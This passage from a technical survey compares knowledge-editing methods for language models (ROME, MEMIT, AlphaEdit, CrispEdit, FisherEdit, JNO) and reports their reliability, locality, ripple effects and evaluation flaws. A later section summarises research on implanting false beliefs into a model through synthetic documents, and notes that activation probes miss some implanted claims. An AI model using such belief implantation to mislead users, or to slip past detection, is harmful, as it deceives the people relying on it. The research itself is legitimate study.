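| Editor, LLaMA3 (8B) | Reliability, 5,000 edits | Reliability, 10,000 edits | Locality, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT with past edits protected | 87.1% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BetaEdit | 89.0% | 73.2% | 10.2% |

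BetaEdit prevented collapse, and the edited model still scored 57.4 on the general-knowledge test MMLU. But the unedited model had answered 21.8% of the locality questions correctly, and the edited model lost more than half of those correct answers. Removing either of BetaEdit's two changes reduced reliability to zero by 5,000 edits.

GEdit protects fewer directions than AlphaEdit, but allows no change along them. It chooses the directions that account for most of the variation in ordinary keys, for example 85%, and penalizes change along the rest. Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits to GPT2-XL, GPT-J and LLaMA3, in batches of 1, 20 and 200, and averaged the results over three orderings of the edits.

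With one edit at a time on CounterFact, LLaMA3 again scored zero on all three measures after AlphaEdit, but its generality was 64.7% after GEdit. Adding GEdit's exact protection to AlphaEdit raised reliability from 0 to 77.8% and locality from 0 to 10.1%. On GPT-J, locality fell from 14.3% before editing to 6.1% with GEdit and 3.6% with AlphaEdit.

Batch size explains much of the difference between these results and those in the AlphaEdit paper. Fang and colleagues inserted 2,000 facts in 20 batches, so they updated the weights only 20 times. Inserting 10,000 facts one at a time requires 10,000 updates, each of which can alter the associations meant to be preserved. The editing methods that failed in single-fact tests improved rapidly as batch size increased.

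In the GEdit experiments, less disturbance to a layer's outputs didn't always mean fewer wrong answers. At some stages, GEdit disturbed the layer's outputs on ordinary keys more than HSE, a competing editor, but had better locality. Liu and colleagues attribute this to GEdit's protection of the most heavily used directions.

Longer edits cause collapse even sooner. ManiEdit edits passages of ordinary text instead of single facts, and every competing editor tested on this task collapsed within 100 to 200 edits. ManiEdit penalises disturbance on ordinary keys, as MEMIT does, and uses a null space only to protect earlier edits. It also chooses tokens whose keys have a large kᵀC⁻¹k, because editing them disturbs ordinary keys less. After 500 edits with ManiEdit, most general-ability scores were within 1 to 2% of their original values.

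### Does the fact have to be in the edited layer?

Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit by causal tracing, which has three steps:

- Run the model on a factual prompt and record its internal states.
- Run it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, so that it usually loses the answer.
- Repeat the noisy run, but restore selected states from the first run and see how much of the answer's probability returns.

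Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Noise reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. The strongest effects came from the middle layers, and ROME's edits also generalised best there. The researchers took this agreement as evidence that these layers store the facts.

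In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether the agreement held for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J had learned and used ROME to edit each one at several layers. Many of the facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit. If edits work best where the model stores the fact, they should work better at layers with strong tracing effects.

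A larger tracing effect did not predict greater edit success. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. ROME achieved more than 96% of the maximum possible improvement in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last.

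Hase and colleagues also devised an editing task that closely resembles tracing: the editor has to restore the correct answer to a noisy prompt. Tracing did predict editing success here, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

An edit can succeed without replacing the stored fact because every layer adds its output to the same hidden state. If a layer adds a strong enough signal for "Paris", the model will answer "Paris" even if the information about Seattle came from elsewhere. ROME's success is therefore weak evidence about where the model stored the original fact. This doesn't invalidate the limit on disturbance, because the formula for Δ uses only the edited layer's keys and the required change in its output.

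The choice of token has a much clearer effect on repeated edits. Liu, Liu and Li compared editing at the subject's last token with editing at the prompt's last token, protecting earlier edits in both cases. After 300 edits to LLaMA3, reliability was 96.8% with the subject token and 54.7% with the prompt token. After 2,000 edits, the figures were 95.6% and 0%. Many prompts end in the same word, such as "is", so their keys are similar and the edits interfere with one another. Edits about the same person can also interfere, because they share a subject key. CounterFact and ZSRE mostly avoid this by giving each edit a different subject.

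## Editing along directions that barely affect other outputs

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit measure a weight change by its effect on one layer's output. CrispEdit, which Ikram and colleagues introduced in February 2026, measures it by its effect on the model's final predictions. It works mostly like ordinary fine-tuning on the new answers, but it removes from each gradient the part estimated using K-FAC to cause large changes in predictions on reference text. It doesn't require identifying which words in a prompt name the subject.

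### Rotate, mask and step

Before any editing, a program runs the original model on Wikipedia text and collects K-FAC's activation matrix A and gradient matrix S for each layer it will edit. The eigenvectors of A (U_A) and S (U_S) give the layer's input and output directions. K-FAC approximates the curvature for a pair of input and output directions as the product of their eigenvalues. In a mask M, the program puts a 0 for the pairs with the largest products, enough of them to account for a chosen share of the total curvature, such as 90%. It puts a 1 for all other pairs.

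For each batch of edits, CrispEdit then repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the gradient Q of the edit loss for the layer's weights.
2. Rotate the gradient into the input and output directions, which gives U_SᵀQU_A.
3. Multiply each entry by the matching entry of M, so that the high-curvature entries become zero.
4. Rotate the result back and use it to update the weights.

As a formula, with ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the projected gradient is

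Q′ = U_S [(U_SᵀQU_A) ⊙ M] U_Aᵀ.

The program never has to form the projection matrix itself, which would be as large as the layer's exact G.

Suppose a layer has two input directions and two output directions, and A and S each have eigenvalues 1 and 0.01. Multiplying each eigenvalue of A by each eigenvalue of S gives 1, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.0001.

| | Input direction 1 | Input direction 2 |
|---|---|---|
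| Output direction 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Output direction 2 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The top-left entry accounts for 98% of the total, so a 90% threshold blocks it and leaves the other three free. A projection that used only A would block the whole first column.

CrispEdit-Seq handles edits that arrive in groups. After each group of 100, it collects A and S for those edits, averages them into the stored matrices, and calculates a new mask. Later edits therefore avoid directions that matter to earlier edits as well as to the reference text. The stored matrices never grow, and the developer can discard the old edits.

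For two of their three datasets, Ikram and colleagues started CrispEdit-Seq with 30 reference texts. They may have used so few because, if the average counts every text equally, a group of 100 edits would hardly affect statistics from 10,000 texts.

### Why AlphaEdit's exact limit is stricter

AlphaEdit aims for weight changes Δ that satisfy Δa = 0 for the activations a of every reference input. Ikram and colleagues prove that any such change to a single layer also lies in the null space of that layer's Gauss-Newton matrix G:

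- If Δa = 0 for an input, the layer's output doesn't change, so the model's output doesn't either. With δ as the same weight change written as a vector, this means Jδ = 0.
- δᵀGδ is the average of (Jδ)ᵀH(Jδ) over the reference inputs, so it is also zero.
- G has no negative eigenvalues, so δᵀGδ can be zero only if Gδ = 0.

A weight change can preserve the model's output on the reference inputs without meeting AlphaEdit's condition. Suppose a layer with four weights computes s = Wa, the model's output is s₁ + s₂, and the only reference input has a = (1, 0). AlphaEdit's condition fixes both weights that multiply the first activation. But raising the first of these weights by 1 and lowering the second by 1 changes s to (s₁ + 1, s₂ − 1), which leaves the model's output the same. AlphaEdit's condition leaves two independent directions for changing the weights, while G leaves three. K-FAC can represent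 this case because (1, −1) is an eigenvector of S with an eigenvalue of zero.

An advantage of AlphaEdit's stricter condition is that it keeps the reference outputs exactly the same however large the weight change is. A direction in the null space of G is safe only for small changes, because the quadratic approximation becomes inaccurate for larger ones.

The proof also applies only to exact null spaces, and neither editor uses one in practice. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that AlphaEdit's default projection on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct removes only a few dozen of the layer's 14,336 input directions. Turning the projection off left edit success and locality about the same. AlphaEdit's penalty on large weight changes mattered much more. Making the projection remove more directions improved locality but reduced reliability and generality. So although AlphaEdit's exact condition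 is stricter than CrispEdit's, its default projection hardly restricts edits.

### A test with exact curvature

Ikram and colleagues first compared projections on LeNet-5, an image classifier small enough to calculate its curvature exactly. They trained it to 99% accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothing while projecting each gradient. They measured accuracy on both datasets as they varied the share of curvature the projection removed, from about 21% to 99.99999%.

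Projections based on the full second-derivative matrix of the loss gave the best tradeoff between the two tasks. Those based on the Gauss-Newton matrix, K-FAC or EK-FAC did nearly as well, but those based on activations alone were clearly worse. This small test recalculated the projection whenever the weights had moved by more than 25%, whereas CrispEdit calculates its mask only once for language models. The test therefore doesn't show how well a mask works after the weights have moved far from their starting values.

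### Three thousand edits to LLaMA-3

In the main test, Ikram and colleagues made 3,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct from each of the datasets ZsRE, CounterFact and WikiBigEdit. CrispEdit changed five layers at once. The researchers asked the edited model each question both on its own and with context, meaning an instruction to answer the question and a cue for the answer. The model wrote its own answers, and GPT-4o-mini graded them.

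The competing methods included several forms of fine-tuning. LoRA trains small additions to the weight matrices, LocBF-FT trains one carefully chosen layer, and Adam-NSCL uses activations to project gradients. UltraEdit calculates weight changes directly from a model's activations and gradients. The table gives reliability in percent, first with context and then without it.

| Editor | ZsRE | CounterFact | WikiBigEdit |
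|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 / 2.9 | 1.2 / 0.3 | 9.3 / 16.4 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| MEND | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 / 48.1 | 74.9 / 50.5 | 72.9 / 73.9 |
| Adam-NSCL | 16.6 / 1.9 | 19.1 / 1.7 | 13.6 / 3.4 |
| UltraEdit | 20.0 / 22.7 | 18.1 / 10.2 | 59.2 / 55.4 |
| LocBF-FT | 69.5 / 25.2 | 61.1 / 10.9 | 50.4 / 16.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.8 / 9.9 | 12.3 / 1.6 | 23.3 / 4.2 |
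| Fine-tuning, sequential | 3.6 / 0.9 | 19.1 / 1.3 | 13.4 / 1.8 |
| LoRA | 9.1 / 18.7 | 13.2 / 9.5 | 30.0 / 27.0 |
| LoRA, sequential | 4.4 / 1.3 | 6.5 / 1.6 | 20.9 / 7.9 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 / 57.4 | 79.4 / 38.4 | 77.0 / 28.4 |
| CrispEdit-Seq | 71.1 / 72.8 | 66.5 / 39.1 | 66.7 / 40.8 |

The next table shows how the ZsRE edits affected general abilities. MMLU tests knowledge, IFEval tests instruction-following, ARC-Challenge contains science questions and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

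| Editor | MMLU | IFEval | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 69.3 | 58.0 | 73.5 |
| MEMIT | 22.9 | 0.0 | 23.5 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 22.9 | 18.2 | 26.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 52.7 | 47.7 | 40.5 | 45.5 |
| Adam-NSCL | 69.2 | 29.6 | 42.0 | 39.5 |
| UltraEdit | 69.3 | 72.5 | 54.5 | 73.0 |
| LocBF-FT | 69.5 | 70.1 | 54.0 | 75.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.3 | 45.0 | 43.0 | 50.0 |
| Fine-tuning, sequential | 68.8 | 19.4 | 40.5 | 6.5 |
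| LoRA | 67.8 | 70.8 | 56.0 | 71.0 |
| LoRA, sequential | 67.3 | 64.6 | 47.0 | 67.0 |
| CrispEdit | 69.5 | 67.9 | 55.0 | 76.0 |
| CrispEdit-Seq | 67.8 | 70.2 | 52.0 | 74.0 |

MEMIT and MEND ruined the model. AlphaEdit made most of its edits successfully but lowered the model's GSM8K score by 28 points, while CrispEdit left that score about the same. Each of these tests used only 200 questions, so CrispEdit's rise from 73.5 to 76.0 amounts to five more correct answers and is probably chance, but AlphaEdit's drop of 56 answers is too large to attribute to chance. Ikram and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. MEMIT's ruined model scored 51.3 on it, slightly above the original's 50.7, so a high score there is little evidence that an editor preserved anything.

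CrispEdit's lead over AlphaEdit in reliability is less secure than its lead in preservation. Ikram and colleagues tried seven curvature thresholds on the same 3,000 ZsRE edits, and the reported reliability of 80.5% came from the best threshold, 70%. At a threshold of 90%, which they used for the other two datasets, reliability was 71.2%, about the same as AlphaEdit's, but the GSM8K score was still 73.0. Low thresholds can also harm preservation, as on CounterFact, where the GSM8K score fell to 43.5 at a threshold of 50%.

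AlphaEdit did better than CrispEdit on CounterFact and WikiBigEdit when questions came without context, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. On WikiBigEdit, its reliability was 73.9%, compared with 28.4% for CrispEdit. UltraEdit reached 55.4% on the same questions, and the edited model still scored 74.5 on GSM8K, so preserving general abilities didn't require a reliability score as low as CrispEdit's.

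On CounterFact, raising the threshold from 90% to 95%, which blocks more curvature, increased reliability without context from 38.4% to 46.3% but lowered reliability with context from 79.4% to 72.0%. The gain without context may occur because stronger protection preserves the model's tendency to stop once it has answered. After ordinary fine-tuning, a model asked about a singer's voice type kept repeating a fragment of the answer, and GPT-4o-mini was instructed to mark repeated answers wrong.

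CrispEdit also did more damage than AlphaEdit to facts similar to the edited ones. Locality on CounterFact, scored as in the ROME tests, fell from 89.4% to 69.1% with AlphaEdit and to 55.2% with CrispEdit. A sample of Wikipedia text, like MEND's random inputs, probably contains few passages close enough to an edit to protect similar facts.

The comparison with AlphaEdit also doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because CrispEdit trained on all 3,000 edits together while AlphaEdit made them in sequence. Tests of BetaEdit and GEdit showed that repeated updates alone can ruin a model. To avoid this, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a sequential update that gives exactly the same weights as making all the edits in a single batch.

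CrispEdit-Seq is therefore fairer to compare with AlphaEdit. With context, its reliability was one point higher than AlphaEdit's on ZsRE, but eight points lower on CounterFact and six points lower on WikiBigEdit. It preserved general abilities much better on all three datasets.

With 10,000 ZsRE edits, CrispEdit's reliability with context was still 77.4%, while AlphaEdit's was 0.3%. Without context, CrispEdit's reliability fell to 31.1%. On the smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, CrispEdit had the highest reliability with context after 3,000 ZsRE edits, at 77.8%, but the model's IFEval score fell from 48.3 to 32.8. With LocBF-FT, reliability was 71.4% and the IFEval score fell only to 42.0.

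### How 100 reference texts can be enough

Ikram and colleagues varied the number of reference texts from 10 to 100,000, with a threshold of 90% and the same ZsRE edits.

| Reference texts | Reliability with context | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 46.8 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 57.5 |
| 50 | 69.8 | 68.3 | 74.0 |
| 100 | 74.2 | 68.1 | 75.0 |
| 500 | 78.4 | 72.3 | 75.0 |
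| 10,000 | 71.2 | 68.4 | 73.0 |
| 100,000 | 69.9 | 68.3 | 72.0 |

A small number of texts is enough partly because every token provides its own activations and gradients. If each text had 500 tokens, 100 texts would provide 50,000 examples. The mask also depends mainly on the largest eigenvalues, and these come from directions that most text uses, so a small sample is enough to find them.

The benchmarks may also measure a fairly general kind of damage. Ordinary fine-tuning hardly affected the model's score on multiple-choice MMLU but lowered its scores by more than 20 points on IFEval and GSM8K, where it has to write its answers. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly damaged the model's ability to write coherent text, which even a few Wikipedia articles exercise. That damage would explain how Wikipedia text could preserve performance on math problems even though few articles contain anything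 like a GSM8K problem.

The result doesn't show that 100 texts can protect every ability. Suppose an ability depends on a direction that only one text in 1,000 uses. A random sample of 100 texts misses that direction about 90% of the time. A larger sample would include such a text, but the direction's average curvature would be so low that a 90% threshold would probably still leave it unprotected. Five general benchmarks would be unlikely to reveal that the ability was lost.

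### What Adam does to a projected gradient

*CurvDelta* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in how CrispEdit updates weights. CrispEdit passes the projected gradient to Adam, a standard optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. This rescaling can turn a direction that barely affects other outputs into one that damages them.

For example, suppose the reference outputs depend on w₁ + 2w₂ and the projected gradient is (2, −1). Plain gradient descent leaves these outputs unchanged because 2 + 2 · (−1) = 0. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount, so it changes the weights in proportion to (1, −1), which changes w₁ + 2w₂.

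Xiao and colleagues' own method, CurvDelta, trains an unrestricted matrix with Adam and projects it onto the allowed directions before adding it to the original weights. This keeps the change to the model in those directions regardless of Adam's updates. To test whether this matters, they made a language model forget some fictitious authors, using either CurvDelta or a version that applied the same projection to gradients, as CrispEdit does. With CurvDelta, the model forgot the authors more successfully and kept more of its other abilities at every learning rate tested.

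CurvDelta also uses a stricter mask, which blocks every pair that includes a high-curvature input or output direction. In the earlier example with four pairs, it would leave only the one with a curvature of 0.0001, while CrispEdit leaves three. The stricter mask takes less memory and time, but it rules out some changes that are nearly harmless by K-FAC's estimate.

Xiao and colleagues also used CrispEdit as a baseline on tasks much larger than fact editing. They trained Llama-2-7B on about 100,000 examples of mathematics or code, using 256 web texts as the reference set, and measured how much general knowledge the model kept. The table gives average scores.

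| Method | Mathematics | Knowledge kept | Code | Knowledge kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 45.6 | 15.9 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 36.0 | 31.7 | 38.5 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with reference texts mixed in | 36.6 | 42.5 | 40.3 | 40.8 |
| CrispEdit | 36.0 | 36.9 | 39.3 | 40.3 |
| CurvDelta | 34.7 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 44.4 |

CrispEdit prevented about a third of the knowledge loss from mathematics training and none of the loss from code training. For mathematics, mixing in the reference texts preserved more knowledge than either projection. On the smaller Gemma-3-1B, however, mixing in these texts made the forgetting from mathematics training worse, while CrispEdit preserved nearly all of the model's knowledge, slightly more than CurvDelta did. Xiao and colleagues don't list CrispEdit among the methods whose learning rates they tuned for these tasks, so better settings might improve its results.

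These runs took thousands of steps, so the weights had more chance to leave the range where a mask from the original model is accurate. Xiao and colleagues found a sign of this in their forgetting experiments with CurvLoRA, a low-rank version of CurvDelta. The quadratic formula underestimated the KL divergence they measured on retained questions, although its predictions rose and fell with the measured values.

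### A separate penalty for each weight

Yang and colleagues object that masks like CrispEdit's can remove directions an edit needs. Their editor, FisherEdit, released in October 2026, allows every direction but charges more for changing some weights than others. It minimises

‖ΔK₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔKₚ‖² + λ Σᵢⱼ FᵢⱼΔᵢⱼ².

As in AlphaEdit, K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, R the changes they require, and Kₚ the keys of earlier edits. Fᵢⱼ estimates how strongly the weight Wᵢⱼ affects the model's predictions. FisherEdit calculates it once, by averaging the squared gradients of the loss on 1,000 MMLU questions.

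Each row of Δ has a separate solution. If rᵢ is the matching row of R, and Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix of that row's values of F, then

Δᵢ = rᵢK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + KₚKₚᵀ + λDᵢ)⁻¹.

The last term in FisherEdit's objective approximates the KL divergence on reference inputs more crudely than K-FAC does, because it uses only the diagonal of the empirical Fisher. But collecting FisherEdit's statistics took only 18 minutes, compared with almost 11 hours for AlphaEdit's.

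Yang and colleagues made about 1,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct in groups of 100 and compared the probabilities of the old and new answers.

| Editor | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 90.2% | 73.3% |
| FisherEdit with equal penalties | 99.9% | 91.0% | 72.2% |
| FisherEdit | 99.9% | 90.9% | 75.7% |

Weighting the penalty by F improved locality by 3.5 points over equal penalties, and 50 MMLU questions were enough for most of this gain. FisherEdit's advantage over AlphaEdit is less certain. When Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three random orderings of the edits, average locality was 73.9% for FisherEdit and 73.8% for AlphaEdit, though FisherEdit's generality was 2.5 points higher. The difference in locality was larger on Ripple, a dataset that tests related facts about the edited subject, where FisherEdit scored 42.3%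 and AlphaEdit scored 33.4% with Olmo-3-7B-Instruct.

Yang and colleagues didn't test CrispEdit, and the published scores aren't comparable because their main tests didn't require the edited models to write out answers. FisherEdit may also be harder to use for long sequences of edits. It stores the keys of every earlier edit, and part of its computation grows with the cube of their number, whereas CrispEdit-Seq's matrices stay the same size.

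## How far an edit should spread, and what locality tests miss

CrispEdit and FisherEdit protect a model's outputs on a reference distribution, which is text that the developer chooses before making any edits. But some outputs besides the edited answer ought to change. If an edit changes who a country's prime minister is, the answer to who the prime minister is married to should change too. The reference distribution therefore has to leave out that question as well as the edited one. If it leaves out too much, however, the edit can damage unrelated facts.

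### Sorting the questions

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of changing the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak. The table extends this example for a model trained on text from 2021.

| Question | Answer before | Answer after | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is married to the British prime minister? | Carrie Johnson | Akshata Murty | Must change |
| In what year was the prime minister born? | 1964 | 1980 | Must change |
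| What is the capital of the UK? | London | London | Must not change |
| Who is married to Boris Johnson? | Carrie Johnson | Carrie Johnson | Must not change |
| Who was prime minister in 2020? | Boris Johnson | Boris Johnson | Must not change |
| Which party does the prime minister belong to? | Conservative | Conservative | Must not change |
| Who is chancellor of the exchequer? | Rishi Sunak | Unclear | Disputed |
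| Where does Boris Johnson live? | Downing Street | Unclear | Disputed |

The answer about the party stays the same only because both men are Conservatives. If the new prime minister were Keir Starmer, as in an example from *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025), the answer would have to change to Labour. No fixed list of reference inputs therefore suits every edit, because a question whose answer should stay the same after one edit may need a new answer after another.

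The last two answers are probably out of date after the edit, but the edit doesn't supply new ones. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Believe It or Not* when they trained a model to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law. That claim alone doesn't settle whether a year on Earth is still the same length. So they wrote several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, which decides at least some of the disputed cases. A developer who doesn't want to do this can leave disputed questions out of the reference distribution.

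If the reference inputs include a question whose answer must change, a limit on D can rule out a correct edit. Suppose the question asks who the prime minister's spouse is. The original model gives Carrie Johnson a probability of 0.9 and Akshata Murty 0.001, and a correct edit changes these to 0.01 and 0.9. If each name is one token, the forward KL divergence on this question is about 4.05 nats. If one reference input in 100 is a question like this, the correct edit adds about 0.04 to D, and a limit of 0.01 would rule it out.

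### RippleEdits and MQuAKE

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call the further changes that an edit implies its ripple effects. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, takes facts from the database Wikidata and uses hand-written rules to work out which related facts an edit should change. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, for example, there are six kinds of test:

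- The new sibling's siblings now include Prince.
- Questions about the professions of Prince's siblings have a new answer.
- So do questions about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince.
- The edit also applies to "Prince Rogers Nelson".
- Prince's existing sister is still his sister.
- Prince's mother is still the same person.

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, counting only successful edits and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. Average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%. The methods did well on other names for the subject, with accuracy of at least 86.8%, but much worse on logical consequences. For ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on these consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and only 5.5% for popular ones, which have more related facts to update. On LLaMA, putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that"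 scored 29 points higher than ROME.

In samples of 200 failures, the model kept its old answer at most 32% of the time. Otherwise it gave a wrong answer, produced unrelated text or declined to answer. So an edit that spreads too little can still change many outputs.

MQuAKE uses questions that depend on a chain of two to four facts, such as the one about the prime minister's spouse. Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of them correctly. After MEMIT changed one or more facts in each chain, the model could recall every separate fact in 91.3% of chains but gave the new final answer in only 7.0%. With ROME, it gave the new final answer in 7.4%, or 19.9% when it wrote out its reasoning first. The scores are probably low because these editors choose a value that makes the model say "Rishi Sunak", without requiring that the value also help the model find Sunak's spouse.

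### Spreading further without doing more damage

Later editors do somewhat better. In PropMEND, Liu, Durrett and Choi train MEND's editing network on questions about an edit's consequences instead of on rephrasings. They also found that in 31.9% of RippleEdits test questions, the answer appears word for word in the edit, so a model can succeed by copying. The table gives accuracy for a 1-billion-parameter model on questions whose answers should reflect the edit.

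| Method | Answer appears in the edit | Answer doesn't appear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| Ordinary training on the new fact | 76.0% | 7.8% |
| MEMIT | 17.0% | 12.7% |
| New fact placed in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% |

Some of these questions were impossible for such a small model because they required facts it might not have learned, such as who Starmer's siblings are. Liu and colleagues therefore made a second test using well-known countries, people and other entities. PropMEND answered 64.0% of questions correctly when its training had covered the same entities and relations, but only 17.7% in the hardest test, where its training had covered neither, so it had mostly learned how particular kinds of fact spread.

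Spreading an edit to related facts is only useful if other facts stay correct. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five editors on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed did, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. Editors that spread more of the changes didn't always damage more of the other facts. GLAME spread 68.2% of the changes and damaged 54.5% of the other facts, while AlphaEdit spread 66.8% and damaged 71.2%.

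Damage was more common when a preserved fact's key was close to the edited one. ROME's formula leads one to expect this. When the output for the edited key k∗ changes by r, the output for another key k changes by

r · (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗).

Questions about Prince's sibling and Prince's mother produce nearly the same key at the last token of "Prince", so the layer adds nearly the same vector for both.

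Huang and colleagues introduced JNO, an editor that chooses new values for the edit and its consequences together. It penalises large changes at keys close to those of preserved facts, and it rejects an edit when the chosen values don't produce the intended answers. The table gives RippleEdits scores for LLaMA3 (8B).

| Editor | Edited fact | Logical consequences | Other facts about the subject |
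|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 55.7 |
| JNO without refusals | 98.9 | 66.4 | 66.5 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 72.4 |

JNO therefore loses about three points of reliability, mostly because it refuses 3.7% of edits, but gains 12 and 17 points elsewhere. However, it needs a program to first list which facts to change and which to preserve. In an audit of 600 edits from three datasets, about 90% of these lists had no errors. The lists came from logical rules, which are easier to write for siblings than for the disputed questions about Sunak and Johnson.

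### Direct edits and synthetic documents

Slocum and colleagues compared direct editing with training on many documents that treat a claim as true. They used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and 24 false claims, ranging from plausible recent events to the inverse cube law. For each claim, they generated 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, totaling about 20 million tokens, and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit and split the same description of the claim into single-sentence facts. They gave a third version of the model the claim in a system prompt, the best of 20 written by another model.

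One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A second model classified each answer as fitting the false claim or the true one. Prompting and training on synthetic documents both affected these indirect answers, but AlphaEdit mostly didn't. When another model argued against the claim over four turns, the prompted model often gave it up, while the model trained on documents usually defended it. Every method was less effective for the most absurd claims.

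Slocum and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to separate false claims from true ones using a smaller model's activations. The classifiers caught most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed every claim the documents made about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about events shortly before then.

The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it is designed for short facts with a clear subject and object. Clauses from a long description often lost their context when shortened or became too wordy to edit well. But giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each fact did not consistently improve its results. The synthetic-document method also needed far more training, typically 2,000 to 10,000 documents (1 to 5 million tokens) before the model adopted the false claims.

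Training on synthetic documents alone spread some claims too far. A model trained this way on a false account of how the drug Relyvrio won approval would bring up Relyvrio when a user asked about careers in healthcare policy. A test that checks only whether an unrelated answer is still correct could miss this. Mixing in web pages reduced the problem, and so did starting each synthetic document with a marker that the model wasn't trained to predict. In a small Qwen 3 model, Slocum and colleagues also tried a KL penalty on the web pages. The penalty reduced unwanted mentions and barely weakened the implanted claim when its weight was very large (100 to 1,000), but it worked less well than the marker.

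### Scores that give away the answer

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that common scoring methods greatly overstate how often edits succeed. They collected questions that models had answered wrongly and used six editing methods to correct the answers, one edit at a time. Under the usual scoring, average reliability was about 96%. When Llama-2-7b-chat had to write its own answers, its average was 38.5%. The average over three models also fell on the older datasets, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

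One cause is that the scoring program supplies the correct preceding tokens at each step. Suppose the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", with each name as one token, and the edited model starts with "Albert". The program records one error, then supplies "Wilhelm" as the first token. The model may well continue with "Conrad" and "Röntgen" and score two out of three, although a user would have seen a wrong answer. With a task instruction in the prompt, letting the model generate freely lowered WISE's score on Llama-3-8b from 83.8% to 59.2% and ROME's from 93.0% to 85.1%.

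The program also cuts off the answer at the correct length. The next table shows the effect of letting Llama-3-8b end its own answers, with a second model grading them and no task instruction.

| Editor | Cut to the correct length | Stopped by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100.0% | 20.2% |
| ROME | 95.4% | 47.8% |
| MEMIT | 88.6% | 46.1% |
| GRACE | 99.2% | 30.1% |
| WISE | 70.0% | 4.6% |

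Without the cut-off, a model might repeat Röntgen's name indefinitely. Another model correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, then added that the day "ends at noon on April 2nd". Task instructions helped models stop, but ROME's score still fell from 78.3% to 55.6%.

Locality scores have the same defect. After 1,000 sequential edits with FT-M, Llama-2-7b-chat's locality was 42.0% under the usual scoring and 7.2% under free generation. Yang and colleagues measured an average locality of 21.3% under free generation across all editors and models. GRACE scored 100% but got at most 2.2% of its edits right, so a high locality score can mean that an editor has done very little.

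### Damage to unedited facts

The questions in locality tests usually come without any supporting documents. Deployed models often receive documents from a search system and have to choose between those and what they learned in training. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, measured how editing affects this choice for facts that nobody edited. For a question q and a passage c, the measure is

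M = log P(alternative answer | q, c) − log P(remembered answer | q, c).

If the passage asserts the alternative, a positive M means that the model favours the passage over its memory.

Anand made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using LoRA with cautious settings. The model's MMLU score stayed at 62.75%. But on passages with false claims, the standard deviation of M across 174 unedited facts fell by 36%, so the model's preference varied less from fact to fact. The average of M understates the change because increases for some facts cancel decreases for others.

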